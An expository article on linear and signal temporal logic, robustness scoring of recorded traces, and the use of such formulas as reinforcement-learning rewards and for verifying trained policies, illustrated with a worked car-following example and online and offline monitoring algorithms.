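# Temporal-logic rewards and the verification of reinforcement learning agents

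## Specifications, recorded signals and trained agents

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time. A formula can express that a car always keeps four metres' distance, or that a spacecraft reaches its dock within ten seconds, and a computer can check whether a given recording complies. Computer scientists took up temporal logic in the 1970s to reason about programs, and in the 2000s engineers extended it to physical quantities such as distance and voltage. Since the mid-2010s researchers have also used the formulas to train software agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters alone how it will behave. Training therefore leaves open whether the agent obeys the formula, and engineers can use the same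 formula to investigate.

### Checking recordings against requirements

A cyber-physical system, such as a car with its cruise controller, combines a physical process with software that senses and acts on it. Before building such a system, designers simulate it under many conditions and record the results. Each quantity that varies over time is a signal, and the finite recording of one run's signals is a trace. Someone must then decide which traces are acceptable. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh et al., 2018) describes this work as reducing a behaviour that may be very long and involve many variables to a few bits or numbers.

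Engineers have traditionally checked recorded signals, or traces, against requirements by looking at plots or by writing a separate script for each requirement. Temporal logic offers a general alternative, in which the engineer writes the requirement once as a formula, called the specification, and a program called a monitor checks whether each trace satisfies it. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give a typical requirement from chip design: the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. They applied their monitoring tool to a flash memory and a memory interface, both from industrial partners. They note that monitoring catches faults but doesn't guarantee that the design is correct, and that few traces are available because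 simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit's operation often takes hours or days.

For digital hardware and some software, model checking is a stronger method than checking a sample of runs. An algorithm explores every possible execution of a finite model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns one that does not. Oded Maler, who worked on both methods at the VERIMAG laboratory in Grenoble, says in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that exhaustive verification needs a very faithful model of the system, requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. He thinks that faithful models and complete requirements exist only for some hardware and software components, and even there only for purely computational properties. Software is unusual in having a chain of exact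 models from the program text down to the transistors, whereas a model of an engine or a tyre is a useful approximation.

Bartocci and colleagues call complete formal verification of cyber-physical systems "impossible, if not meaningless". This seems right for a real car, since there is no exact model of it to prove anything about. The claim would be too strong if applied to models, because one can prove properties of an approximate model of a car, and the proof applies to the real car as far as the approximation holds.

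Monitoring a system requires much less than verifying it. Maler describes verification as showing that the set of all a system's behaviours lies inside the set that the specification allows, and monitoring as checking whether one behaviour belongs to the allowed set. Checking one behaviour doesn't require a model, so the trace may come from a real vehicle or from a simulator whose inner workings nobody understands. But monitoring covers only the traces it checks, so passing a thousand traces doesn't establish that the system's other behaviours satisfy the specification.

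### Two temporal logics

The idea of applying temporal logic to computer programs comes from *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Much of the earlier work on program correctness concerned programs that compute something and stop, so "correct" could mean that the final output was right. An operating system has no final output, because it is supposed to run indefinitely and respond to whatever comes in. For such programs, Pnueli borrowed two operators from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic. He read F p as "it will be that p" and G p as "henceforth always p", counting the present as part of the future. He could combine them to write G(p → F q), which means "whenever p is true, q will be true then or later". This formula can express the requirement that a system eventually grants (q) any request it receives (p).

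The logic now in standard use under the name linear temporal logic, or LTL, also has operators for "next" and "until". It builds its formulas out of atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the brake light is on". The grammar is

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

where p stands for any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations built from these in the usual way. So are Pnueli's two operators: F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, since "always φ" means the same as "never not φ". A formula is true or false at a position t in a sequence of states, as follows.

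| Written | Read aloud | True at position t when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | "next φ" | φ is true at position t + 1 |
| F φ | "eventually φ" | φ is true at t or at some later position |
| G φ | "always φ" | φ is true at t and at every later position |
| φ U ψ | "φ until ψ" | ψ is true at t or some later position, and φ is true at every position from t up to that one |

The whole sequence satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 0. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F p, "always eventually p", means that at every moment p is true then or later, so p keeps recurring for ever. F G p, "eventually always p", means that from some moment onwards p is always true.

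LTL specifies the order of events but not the time between them. Pnueli considered whether a system that is going to respond will do so within ten seconds to be a further domain of questions. When time advances in equal steps, one can count the steps with X. To say that q follows every p after two or three steps, Bartocci and colleagues write G(p → (X X q ∨ X X X q)). They note that this method becomes cumbersome for long delays. It also fails in continuous time, where there is no next moment.

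Signal temporal logic, or STL, which Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, deals with both time and quantity. Its basic statements are inequalities on real-valued signals, and its temporal operators carry time intervals:

φ ::= μ ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here μ is any function that computes a number from the current values of the signals. The statement d ≥ 4, for instance, has μ = d − 4. An inequality is true at time t if it is true of the values at t, and "not" and "and" work as before. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "φ₁ until, between a and b from now, φ₂", is true at t if φ₂ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b and φ₁ is true at all times between t and t′. The other two operators follow as in LTL. One reads F[a,b] φ as "at some time between a and b from now, φ", and G[a,b] φ as "at all times between a and b from now, φ". The chip requirement becomes

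G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)))

with ↑trigger true at the instants when the trigger rises.

In the nested formula, "from now" means that the interval [0,300] starts at the moment picked out by the F in front of it, not at the start of the recording. That moment is at most 600 units after the trigger.

Definitions differ in details, such as whether φ₁ in an until-formula must already be true at t itself. The choice of how to handle finite traces matters more. LTL formulas are usually interpreted over infinite sequences, so a recording that ends needs a convention. Bartocci and colleagues count "eventually φ" as true only if φ occurs before the recording ends, and "always φ" as true if nothing in the recording violates φ. STL also has a numerical reading, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. A first example needs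 only the true-or-false reading.

### A car following another

One car follows another on a road. The gap between them, d, in metres, sampled once a second, is:

| t (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (metres) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The specification is

G[0,6](d ≥ 4) ∧ F[0,4] G[0,2](8 ≤ d ≤ 15)

In words, the gap is at least 4 metres at all times from 0 to 6 seconds, and at some time from 0 to 4 seconds a two-second stretch begins throughout which the gap is between 8 and 15 metres. We call the first condition the distance clause and the second the settling clause. The double inequality in the settling clause is short for (d − 8 ≥ 0) ∧ (15 − d ≥ 0).

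The distance clause is true because the smallest of the seven samples, 6 at t = 3, is at least 4.

In the settling clause, the inner formula G[0,2](8 ≤ d ≤ 15) is true at a time t′ if the samples at t′, t′ + 1 and t′ + 2 are all between 8 and 15 inclusive. The outer F[0,4] requires the inner formula to be true for at least one t′ among 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Stretch begins at | Gaps in the stretch | All between 8 and 15? |
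|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 9, 7 | no |
| 1 | 9, 7, 6 | no |
| 2 | 7, 6, 9 | no |
| 3 | 6, 9, 11 | no |
| 4 | 9, 11, 13 | yes |

One success is enough for "eventually", so the settling clause is true, though only because of the last permitted start. Both clauses are true at t = 0, so the trace satisfies the specification. The latest start is t = 4 and the stretch lasts 2, so the verdict depends only on values up to t = 6, where the recording ends, and doesn't require a convention for unfinished traces.

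The verdict depends on the sampling. A gap of three metres at t = 2.5 would not appear in the seven numbers. Researchers working on learning agents usually accept this, because an agent observes its surroundings at separate moments anyway. For example, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) defines the truth of an STL formula over the moments of observation only.

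A driver who never leaves the kerb satisfies the distance clause as the car in front pulls away, so the settling clause is needed to make the driver follow. Computer scientists describe this contrast with two terms that date back to Leslie Lamport in 1977: a safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made both terms precise by treating a property as a set of infinite runs.

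- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" combines the safety property that φ does not fail before ψ holds with the liveness property that ψ eventually holds.

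A finite trace can conclusively refute a safety requirement, but it can never refute an "eventually" with no time limit, because the required event may still occur after the recording ends. A monitor that reports "false" at the end of the trace is applying a convention that the event must occur before then.

By these definitions, an "eventually" with a deadline is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. The settling clause is therefore strictly a safety property, although its purpose is to make something good happen. In the trace above, the gaps of 7 and 6 metres at t = 2 and t = 3 rule out every stretch except the one that begins at t = 4. If the gap at t = 4 had also been 7 metres, the violation would have been final at that moment, two seconds before the recording ended. In looser usage, "safety" refers to requirements with "never" and "liveness"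 to those with "eventually", with or without a deadline.

### Learning from rewards

Everything so far applies to any driver of the following car. Now suppose the driver is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For the car, the state might consist of the gap and the speeds of both vehicles, and the action might be how hard to accelerate or brake. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function from states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually by changing the parameters of a neural network.

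The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write it as a tuple (S, A, η₀, T), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, η₀ is a probability distribution over initial states, and T is a transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether that is true of a real situation depends on what one counts as the state. The gap by itself would be a poor choice, because a nine-metre gap could be closing fast or opening, which affects what happens next. Including the speeds in the state solves much of this problem.

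An ordinary reward is a function r(s, a) of the state and the action. If r_t is the reward at step t, the discounted return of a run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy produces different runs, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over the runs it could produce. For tasks of fixed length one can drop the discount and add up the rewards.

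The learning algorithm is normally not given T. It learns about the environment only from runs sampled from a simulator, or sometimes from the physical system itself. Sampling uses two operations. Reset puts the environment into an initial state, and step carries out an action and returns a next state drawn according to T.

A reward of the form r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, which causes problems when the task has a temporal structure. In the car example, suppose a designer tries to encourage settling by giving a reward of 1 for every sample with the gap between 8 and 15 metres and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The trace above receives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, for a return of about 3.68. A trace with gaps of 12, 9, 7, 8, 10, 7 and 9 metres receives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, for a return of about 3.82. The second trace has the higher return but violates the specification,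 because no three consecutive samples lie in the band. The designer cannot simply reward the completion of a two-second stretch in the band instead, because the state contains the present gap and speeds but no record of how long the gap has been in the band.

Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point with a robot that must go to a place and come back. The right reward for a step depends on whether the robot is on the outward or the return leg, which its position alone does not determine. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the same difficulty when the reward is a score computed from a whole trace. Such a score depends on the run's history, which breaks the Markov assumption behind most learning algorithms and can make learning unstable or even divergent. The usual remedies add some form of memory to the state, for instance an automaton that tracks progress through the formula.

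### One formula, two jobs

A formula can enter this process at two points. During training, it can supply the reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards mix what the agent should accomplish with which signals will help it learn. For a warehouse robot that must carry boxes without collisions, someone must decide how much a delivery is worth relative to a crash and when to reward partial progress. A formula at least fixes the task before anyone chooses numbers. "Eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" is short, and two people can agree on whether a given run satisfies it.

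After training, people can use the formula to judge the finished agent. They judge the closed loop, which is the policy and its environment running together and responding to each other. The car's braking changes the gap it observes a second later, so the policy partly determines which situations it will have to handle. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy may look sound at every step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run, as small errors compound. One can ask whether every run of the closed loop from a given set of initial states satisfies the formula. Where the environment is random, as when the driver in front brakes unpredictably, one can instead ask for the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run satisfies the formula. One can look for an answer by model checking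 the policy together with its environment, or by simulating runs.

One study can do both jobs. Bozkurt and colleagues derive rewards from an STL formula, train policies on them, and then use the formula again to compare the policies by how often and by what margin they satisfy it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, around the division between methods that encourage a policy to meet a requirement and methods that establish that it does.

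Training an agent on a temporal-logic formula raises its average reward over sampled runs, but that average can be high even when some of the runs violate the formula. Verification covers every run the trained agent may produce in use, including runs that never came up in training, so it needs evidence separate from the training results.

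## Scoring a recorded signal against a formula

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a trace came to the opposite verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) compares two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". The first satisfies it comfortably, but the second satisfies it so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. An engineer who sees only "true" for both has no reason to prefer the first, even though the difference is clear when the signals are plotted.

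Fainekos and Pappas therefore replaced the truth value with a real number, called the robustness of the trace, or its score. A positive score means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it violates it, and the size of the number measures the margin. They worked with metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, extended the definition to STL. They also describe an alternative by Rizk and colleagues, who measured how much the constants in a formula would have to change before a given trace satisfied it. Researchers have since proposed many variants, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the version built from minima and maxima is still the most common in testing and monitoring.

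### Margins in place of truth values

The score is defined recursively, following the structure of the formula. For a fixed trace, ρ(φ, t) denotes the score of φ at time t, and the score of the whole trace is ρ(φ, 0).

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | the value of μ at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
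| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over t′ between t + a and t + b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′) |

The score of an "and" is the lower of its two parts' scores, and the score of an "or" is the higher. "Always" applies "and" across moments, so its score is the minimum over time, while "eventually" applies "or", so its score is the maximum. For "A until B", each permitted moment t′ gets the lowest of B's score at t′ and A's scores up to t′, and the formula gets the highest of these values. In Bartocci and colleagues' version, a statement with no quantity in it, such as "the brake light is on", scores +∞ when true and −∞ when false.

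When the parts of a formula have different units, the choice of units can change which part sets the minimum. Suppose the following car must keep a gap of at least 4 metres and a headway of at least 1.5 seconds, where headway is the time the car would need to cover the gap at its present speed. A car with a gap of 6 metres and a headway of 2 seconds has margins of 2 metres and 0.5 seconds. The minimum is 0.5, so headway appears closer to failing. If the engineer records headway in milliseconds, its margin becomes 500 and the minimum becomes 2, so the gap appears closer to failing even though the car's gap and speed are the same.

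The usual fix is normalisation, which divides each margin by the range that the quantity normally covers. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so the verdict stays the same. But an engineer has to choose the ranges, and that choice determines how many metres count as much as one second.

Even with a single unit, the score depends on how one writes the formula. The inequalities d − 4 ≥ 0 and 2d − 8 ≥ 0 hold for exactly the same gaps, yet under Donzé and Maler's definition the second gets twice the score of the first. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by scoring a basic statement as the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the statement's truth value changes. But their version needs a measure of distance between states, so the problem of units returns when a state includes both metres and seconds.

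### The car's trace, scored

The specification for the following car was G[0,6](d ≥ 4) ∧ F[0,4] G[0,2](8 ≤ d ≤ 15), which combines a distance clause with a settling clause. The table below contains all the numbers needed to score the trace. The band margin is the smaller of d − 8 and 15 − d.

| t (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap d | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
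| d − 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| d − 8 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 − d | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| band margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| score of a stretch starting at t | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | | |

The distance clause scores 2, the smallest entry in the row for d − 4. For the settling clause, each two-second stretch scores the smallest of three consecutive band margins. For example, the stretch starting at 0 scores min(3, 1, −1) = −1. "Eventually" takes the largest of the five stretch scores, which is 1. The whole specification scores min(2, 1) = 1.

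The score of 1 is in metres and comes from the sample at t = 4, when the gap was 9 metres, one metre inside the lower edge of the band.

"Until" works the same way. The formula (d ≥ 4) U[2,6] (d ≥ 10) requires the gap to stay at 4 metres or more until it reaches 10, which must happen between 2 and 6 seconds in. Of the samples from t = 2 to t = 6, only the last two reach 10. At t = 5 the gap exceeds 10 metres by 1, and its smallest margin above 4 metres so far is 2, so this sample scores 1, the smaller of the two. At t = 6 the margins are 3 and 2, so that sample scores 2. The formula's score is the higher of these scores, 2.

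### What the sign and the size guarantee

*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states the two properties that make the score useful. The first is soundness, meaning that a trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. This holds because every rule in the definition keeps the sign matched to the truth value. The smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are positive, the larger is positive exactly when at least one is, and a minus sign swaps positive and negative just as "not" swaps true and false.

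A score of zero is inconclusive. When the gap d is exactly 4 metres, d ≥ 4 is true and its negation is false, but both score 0. Donzé and Maler's earlier paper treats zero as satisfaction. This works for a single "at least" inequality, but it would make both d ≥ 4 and its negation true at 4 metres.

The second property is that if a trace satisfies a formula with score r, every trace that differs from it by less than r at every moment also satisfies the formula. If each basic margin changes by less than r, so does the final score, because the minimum or maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the numbers do. The score therefore stays above zero.

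For the car, this means that any seven gaps satisfy the specification if each differs from the recorded one by less than one metre. If the distance sensor is accurate to half a metre, the true gaps at those seven moments satisfied it. Reducing the gap at t = 4 by 1.1 metres, from 9 to 7.9, would violate it. Fainekos and Pappas point out that this property also allows one simulation to verify many runs. If an engineer can show that all runs from nearby starting points stay within δ of the simulated one, and the simulated run scores more than δ, then all of them satisfy the formula.

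The tolerance applies to the quantities inside the inequalities, as Donzé and Maler's version of the theorem makes explicit. For d ≥ 4, that quantity is the measured gap minus 4. Headway is gap divided by speed, so at low speed a small error in the measured speed can change it a great deal. A headway margin of 0.5 seconds therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed tolerance for speedometer error.

The score can also understate the true margin. Suppose a formula requires the gap to be always between 8 and 12 metres or between 10 and 14, and the gap is a constant 11. Each range has a margin of 1, so the "or" scores 1. But together the ranges cover 8 to 14, so the gap could drift by 3 metres either way without a violation. Fainekos and Pappas give a similar example and show that the score equals the true margin when a trace satisfies a formula built only from "and", "always" and basic statements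 or their negations. "Or" and "eventually" can make the score too small but never too large, so the guarantee still holds.

### When the worst moment hides the rest

A second trace has gaps of 13, 12, 9, 6, 9, 12 and 13 metres. Its gap is never smaller than the first car's and is larger at four of the seven moments. Both traces still score 2 on the distance clause, because the score depends only on the smallest gap, which is 6 at t = 3 in both. Improving one part of a requirement leaves the total unchanged unless that part was the worst, which Singh and Saha (2025) call the shadowing problem in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*.

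One fix is to average over moments instead of taking the minimum, which also suits optimisation software. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) put an averaged score into the cost function of a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of the plan. When the formula contains no "or", the planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. However, an average alone is unsound, because it can be positive even when the signal violates the formula. If the gap at t = 3 had been 3 metres, the car would have violated the distance clause, but the average of d − 4 would still have been 5.1.

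More careful averages keep the sign. Singh and Saha set out one by Mehdipour and colleagues, known as arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, which first scales every margin to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", it combines n scaled margins r₁, …, rₙ as follows:

- if all of them are positive, the score is ((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + rₙ))^(1/n) − 1
- otherwise, it is the sum of the non-positive ones divided by n.

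If there is a violation at any moment, the second case applies. Moments without a violation then add nothing to the sum, so they can't outweigh it. "Or" and "eventually" use the same formulas with the signs reversed. If gaps range from 0 to 20 metres, we divide the margins d − 4 by 20, and the two cars score about 0.27 and 0.32 on the distance clause. The better trace now gets the higher score, and the sign still correctly shows whether a trace satisfies the formula.

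This score lacks the tolerance property. An engineer can still use it to tell whether the trace satisfies the formula, but not how much error the trace could contain before the verdict changed. A scaled score of 0.27 corresponds to about 5.5 metres, yet the first car violates the distance clause if its gap at t = 3 shrinks by more than 2 metres.

Várnai and Dimarogonas proposed another average, called softmax, which gives more weight to the smaller margins. When the smallest margin m is positive, each margin r has weight e^(−ν(r − m)/m), where ν is a constant, and the score is the weighted average. A separate formula for negative margins keeps the sign correct. The score is still sound, but improving a trace can lower it. With ν = 1 and margins of 2 and 1, for example, raising the larger margin to 3 lowers the score from about 1.27 to about 1.24, because that margin loses weight faster than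 it gains value.

Some researchers want a smooth score for a different reason. The minimum has kinks: as a trace changes gradually, the worst moment can jump from one sample to another, and the slope of the score jumps with it. Optimisation methods that follow slopes work better without such jumps. The common replacement for the minimum is the log-sum-exp function,

−(1/β) log(e^(−βr₁) + … + e^(−βrₙ))

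with the corresponding formula for the maximum. The constant β controls the sharpness, and as β grows the result approaches the true minimum.

For any finite β, this version is unsound. A car that stays at exactly 7.9 metres for the whole run never enters the band from 8 to 15, so the true score of the settling clause is −0.1. With β = 1, the smoothed score is about +0.41, because the smoothed maximum over five possible starts raises the score more than the smoothed minimum over three samples lowers it. With β = 10, it is about −0.05, which has the right sign. Each smoothed operator over n values is off by at most (log n)/β, so a smoothed score has the right sign whenever it is larger in magnitude than the total possible error.

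Singh and Saha say that log-sum-exp doesn't prevent shadowing and that the arithmetic-geometric mean and softmax aren't smooth. They designed their own scoring rule to be smooth and free of shadowing, but acknowledge that it is unsound. They argue that soundness is unnecessary when the score is used only as a training reward. To evaluate the trained controllers, they used the ordinary minimum and maximum instead.

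### Lateness

The settling clause allowed five starting times for its two-second stretch, and the car used the last one. If the car had returned to the band one second later, with gaps of 12, 9, 7, 6, 6, 9 and 11 metres, no stretch would have succeeded and the score would have been −1. The original score of 1 metre did not show that a one-second delay would violate the clause.

Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with three signals that all satisfy "x is positive at some time between i₁ and i₂". One is positive for most of the interval, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before i₂. All three reach the same maximum and therefore have the same score, although a tiny delay would make the third fail.

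They address this with a second score, time robustness, measured in seconds. For a basic statement at time t, the left time robustness is how long the statement has kept its present truth value up to t, and the right time robustness is how long it will keep that value after t. Both are negative if the statement is false. The other operators combine these numbers using the same minima and maxima as before. If a trace has a left time robustness of s, delaying the changes in its basic statements' truth values by less than s does not change the verdict. Right time robustness gives the same guarantee for shifts to earlier times.

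In the car's original trace, the statement 8 ≤ d ≤ 15 is true at t = 4 and false one sample before. Its left time robustness at t = 4, counted in whole samples, is 0. The settling clause also scores 0, so it has no room for delay. If the car had returned to the band one second sooner and stayed there, the clause would have scored 1.

Time robustness, by contrast, ignores the size of the margin, so a car one millimetre inside the band counts as much as one in the middle. Donzé and Maler combine the two measures. They fix a margin c, replace every inequality μ ≥ 0 with μ ≥ c, and compute the time robustness of the stricter formula. Repeating this for different values of c shows how much the trace could be delayed while still keeping each margin.

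### What happens between the samples

All the scores so far use seven numbers, but the cars moved continuously. The gap was 7 metres at t = 2 and 6 metres at t = 3, but it could have dropped below 4 metres in between if it can change fast enough.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 4 metres per second. Between the samples at 7 and 6 metres, it reaches its lowest possible value if it falls at full rate for 5/8 of a second, to 7 − 4 × 5/8 = 4.5 metres, and then climbs at full rate to 6. In general, between neighbouring samples a and b taken Δ seconds apart, a signal with maximum rate of change L can't go below (a + b − LΔ)/2. This bound is above 4.5 for every other pair of neighbours in the trace, so the distance clause holds in continuous time. A similar calculation for the last three samples shows that the gap stayed between 8 and 14 metres from t = 4 to t = 6, so the settling clause also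 holds, though the lower bound of 8 metres is exactly the clause's limit.

If the gap can change by up to 6 metres per second, the floor between 7 and 6 becomes (13 − 6)/2 = 3.5 metres. The seven samples are then compatible with a run that violates the distance clause, despite their score of 2. The floor equals the clause's threshold when the maximum rate is 5 metres per second. This maximum can't be derived from the samples and has to come from knowledge of the vehicles, such as how hard they can brake.

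Fainekos and Pappas prove a general result of this kind, on a problem they first addressed in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (2007). Let E be the most that the signal can change in one sampling step. If the samples come at a constant rate and every time bound in the formula falls on a sample, the continuous-time score differs from the sampled score by at most E, under mild conditions on the length of the recording. The continuous signal therefore satisfies the formula if the sampled score is above E, and violates it if the sampled score is below −E.

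The theorem covers nearly any formula, but it is stricter than the direct calculation. For the car at 4 metres per second, E is 4 and the sampled score is 1, so the theorem shows only that the continuous score is between −3 and 5, which doesn't determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. The direct calculation did determine this, by using the samples on both sides of each gap. With a sample every 0.2 seconds, E would be 0.8, and a sampled score of 1 would be enough for the theorem to show that the signal satisfies the formula.

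Sparse sampling can also make a formula true regardless of the signal. If samples are taken at whole seconds, "the gap is at least 4 metres at all times between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds" is true of every trace because no sample falls in that interval. Fainekos and Pappas therefore require the sampling step to be short compared with the intervals in the formula.

### Computing the score of a finished trace

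An offline monitor receives the complete trace. It treats the formula as a tree, with the basic inequalities at the leaves and the outermost operator at the root, and works from the leaves upwards. At each node it computes the subformula's score at every moment, not just at time 0, because the operator above may use any of these scores. In the table for the car's trace, for example, each row came from the rows above it, and the last step took one maximum and one minimum.

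"Always" and "eventually" are the operators that take the most computation. A direct method searches the whole window again for each starting time, which takes about n × w comparisons for n samples and windows of w samples. Donzé and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that finds all the sliding minima or maxima in a single pass.

Lemire's algorithm finds sliding minima by keeping a queue of the values that could still become the minimum of some window. When a new value arrives, the algorithm deletes every larger value from the queue, because the new value will stay in the window longer. It also deletes the value at the front once the window has moved past it. The front of the queue is then always the current minimum.

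The band margins of the car's trace were 3, 1, −1, −2, 1, 3, 2, and each window contains three of them. The 1 displaces the 3 and the −1 displaces the 1, so the minimum of the first full window is −1. The −2 then displaces the −1 and remains the minimum for three windows, while 1 and 3 join the queue behind it. When the final 2 arrives, the −2 has left the window and the 2 displaces the 3, which leaves 1 and 2 in the queue and makes the last minimum 1. The five results, −1, −2, −2, −2 and 1, match the bottom row of the table. Each value enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the number of comparisons is at most about 2n, however long the window is.

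To score an "until" with a time interval, the monitor first rewrites it. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is equivalent to F[a,b] φ₂ ∧ G[0,a](φ₁ U φ₂), where the inner "until" has no time limit, and Donzé and colleagues prove that the two forms also have the same score. The monitor computes the inner "until" in one backward pass through the trace, then applies the sliding-window method to F[a,b] and G[0,a].

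The total running time is proportional to the length of the trace, but it can grow much faster with the depth of the formula. Donzé and colleagues bound it by a constant times |φ| · c^h · n, where |φ| is the number of nodes in the tree, n is the number of samples, c is another constant and h is the largest number of "and" and "until" operators on any path from the root to a leaf, counting "always" and "eventually" as forms of "until". The exponential factor arises because their method joins neighbouring samples with straight lines. Two such lines can cross between samples, each crossing adds a sample, and nested operators can multiply these additions. In their experiments on random formulas with h = 20, the number of samples in the final score signal ranged from a hundredth of the original number to more than 10,000 times it.

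They doubt that people will write such formulas, because deeply nested temporal operators are hard to understand. They also found that long chains of "and" caused no such growth. If a monitor uses only the sampled moments, as in the car example, there are no crossings, and the number of computation steps is roughly the number of operators times the number of samples.

The developers of the Breach toolbox compared its monitor with the one in S-TaLiRo. For a single "eventually" over 100,000 samples, Breach took about 0.02 seconds, and its time barely changed with the length of the interval. S-TaLiRo took 16.6 seconds for the interval from 1 to 2 and 27.3 seconds for the interval from 1 to 31. For "until", Breach took about 0.2 seconds and S-TaLiRo about 8 minutes. S-TaLiRo was faster on an "eventually" over only 100 samples, but the difference is negligible at a few thousandths of a second.

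### Scoring a run that is still going

An offline monitor is of little use when a simulation takes hours and the violation happens in the first minute. An online monitor reads samples as they arrive, so it has to score a run without knowing the rest of the trace. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) do this by computing an interval from the smallest to the largest score that any continuation of the run could produce.

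To compute the interval, the monitor gives each basic inequality a lower and an upper score at every sample. Both equal the actual margin if the sample has arrived; otherwise, they are the smallest and largest margins that the signal's range allows. The monitor then applies the rules for minimum, maximum and sign change to the lower and upper scores, swapping the two under "not".

Suppose the car's sensor reports gaps from 0 to 20 metres. An unseen sample then has a distance margin between −4 and 16, and a band margin between −8 (at a gap of 0) and 3.5 (at a gap of 11.5, the middle of the band). The intervals change as follows.

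| Samples received | Distance clause | Settling clause | Whole specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 to 16 | −8 to 3.5 | −8 to 3.5 |
| up to t = 0 (12 m) | −4 to 8 | −8 to 3.5 | −8 to 3.5 |
| up to t = 1 (9 m) | −4 to 5 | −8 to 3.5 | −8 to 3.5 |
| up to t = 2 (7 m) | −4 to 3 | −1 to 3.5 | −4 to 3 |
| up to t = 3 (6 m) | −4 to 2 | −1 to 3.5 | −4 to 2 |
| up to t = 4 (9 m) | −4 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 1 |
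| up to t = 5 (11 m) | −4 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 1 |
| up to t = 6 (13 m) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first stretch ends at t = 2 with a score of −1. "Eventually" takes the score of the best stretch, so the settling clause can no longer score below −1. The last permitted stretch begins at t = 4 with a band margin of 1, so the clause can score at most 1.

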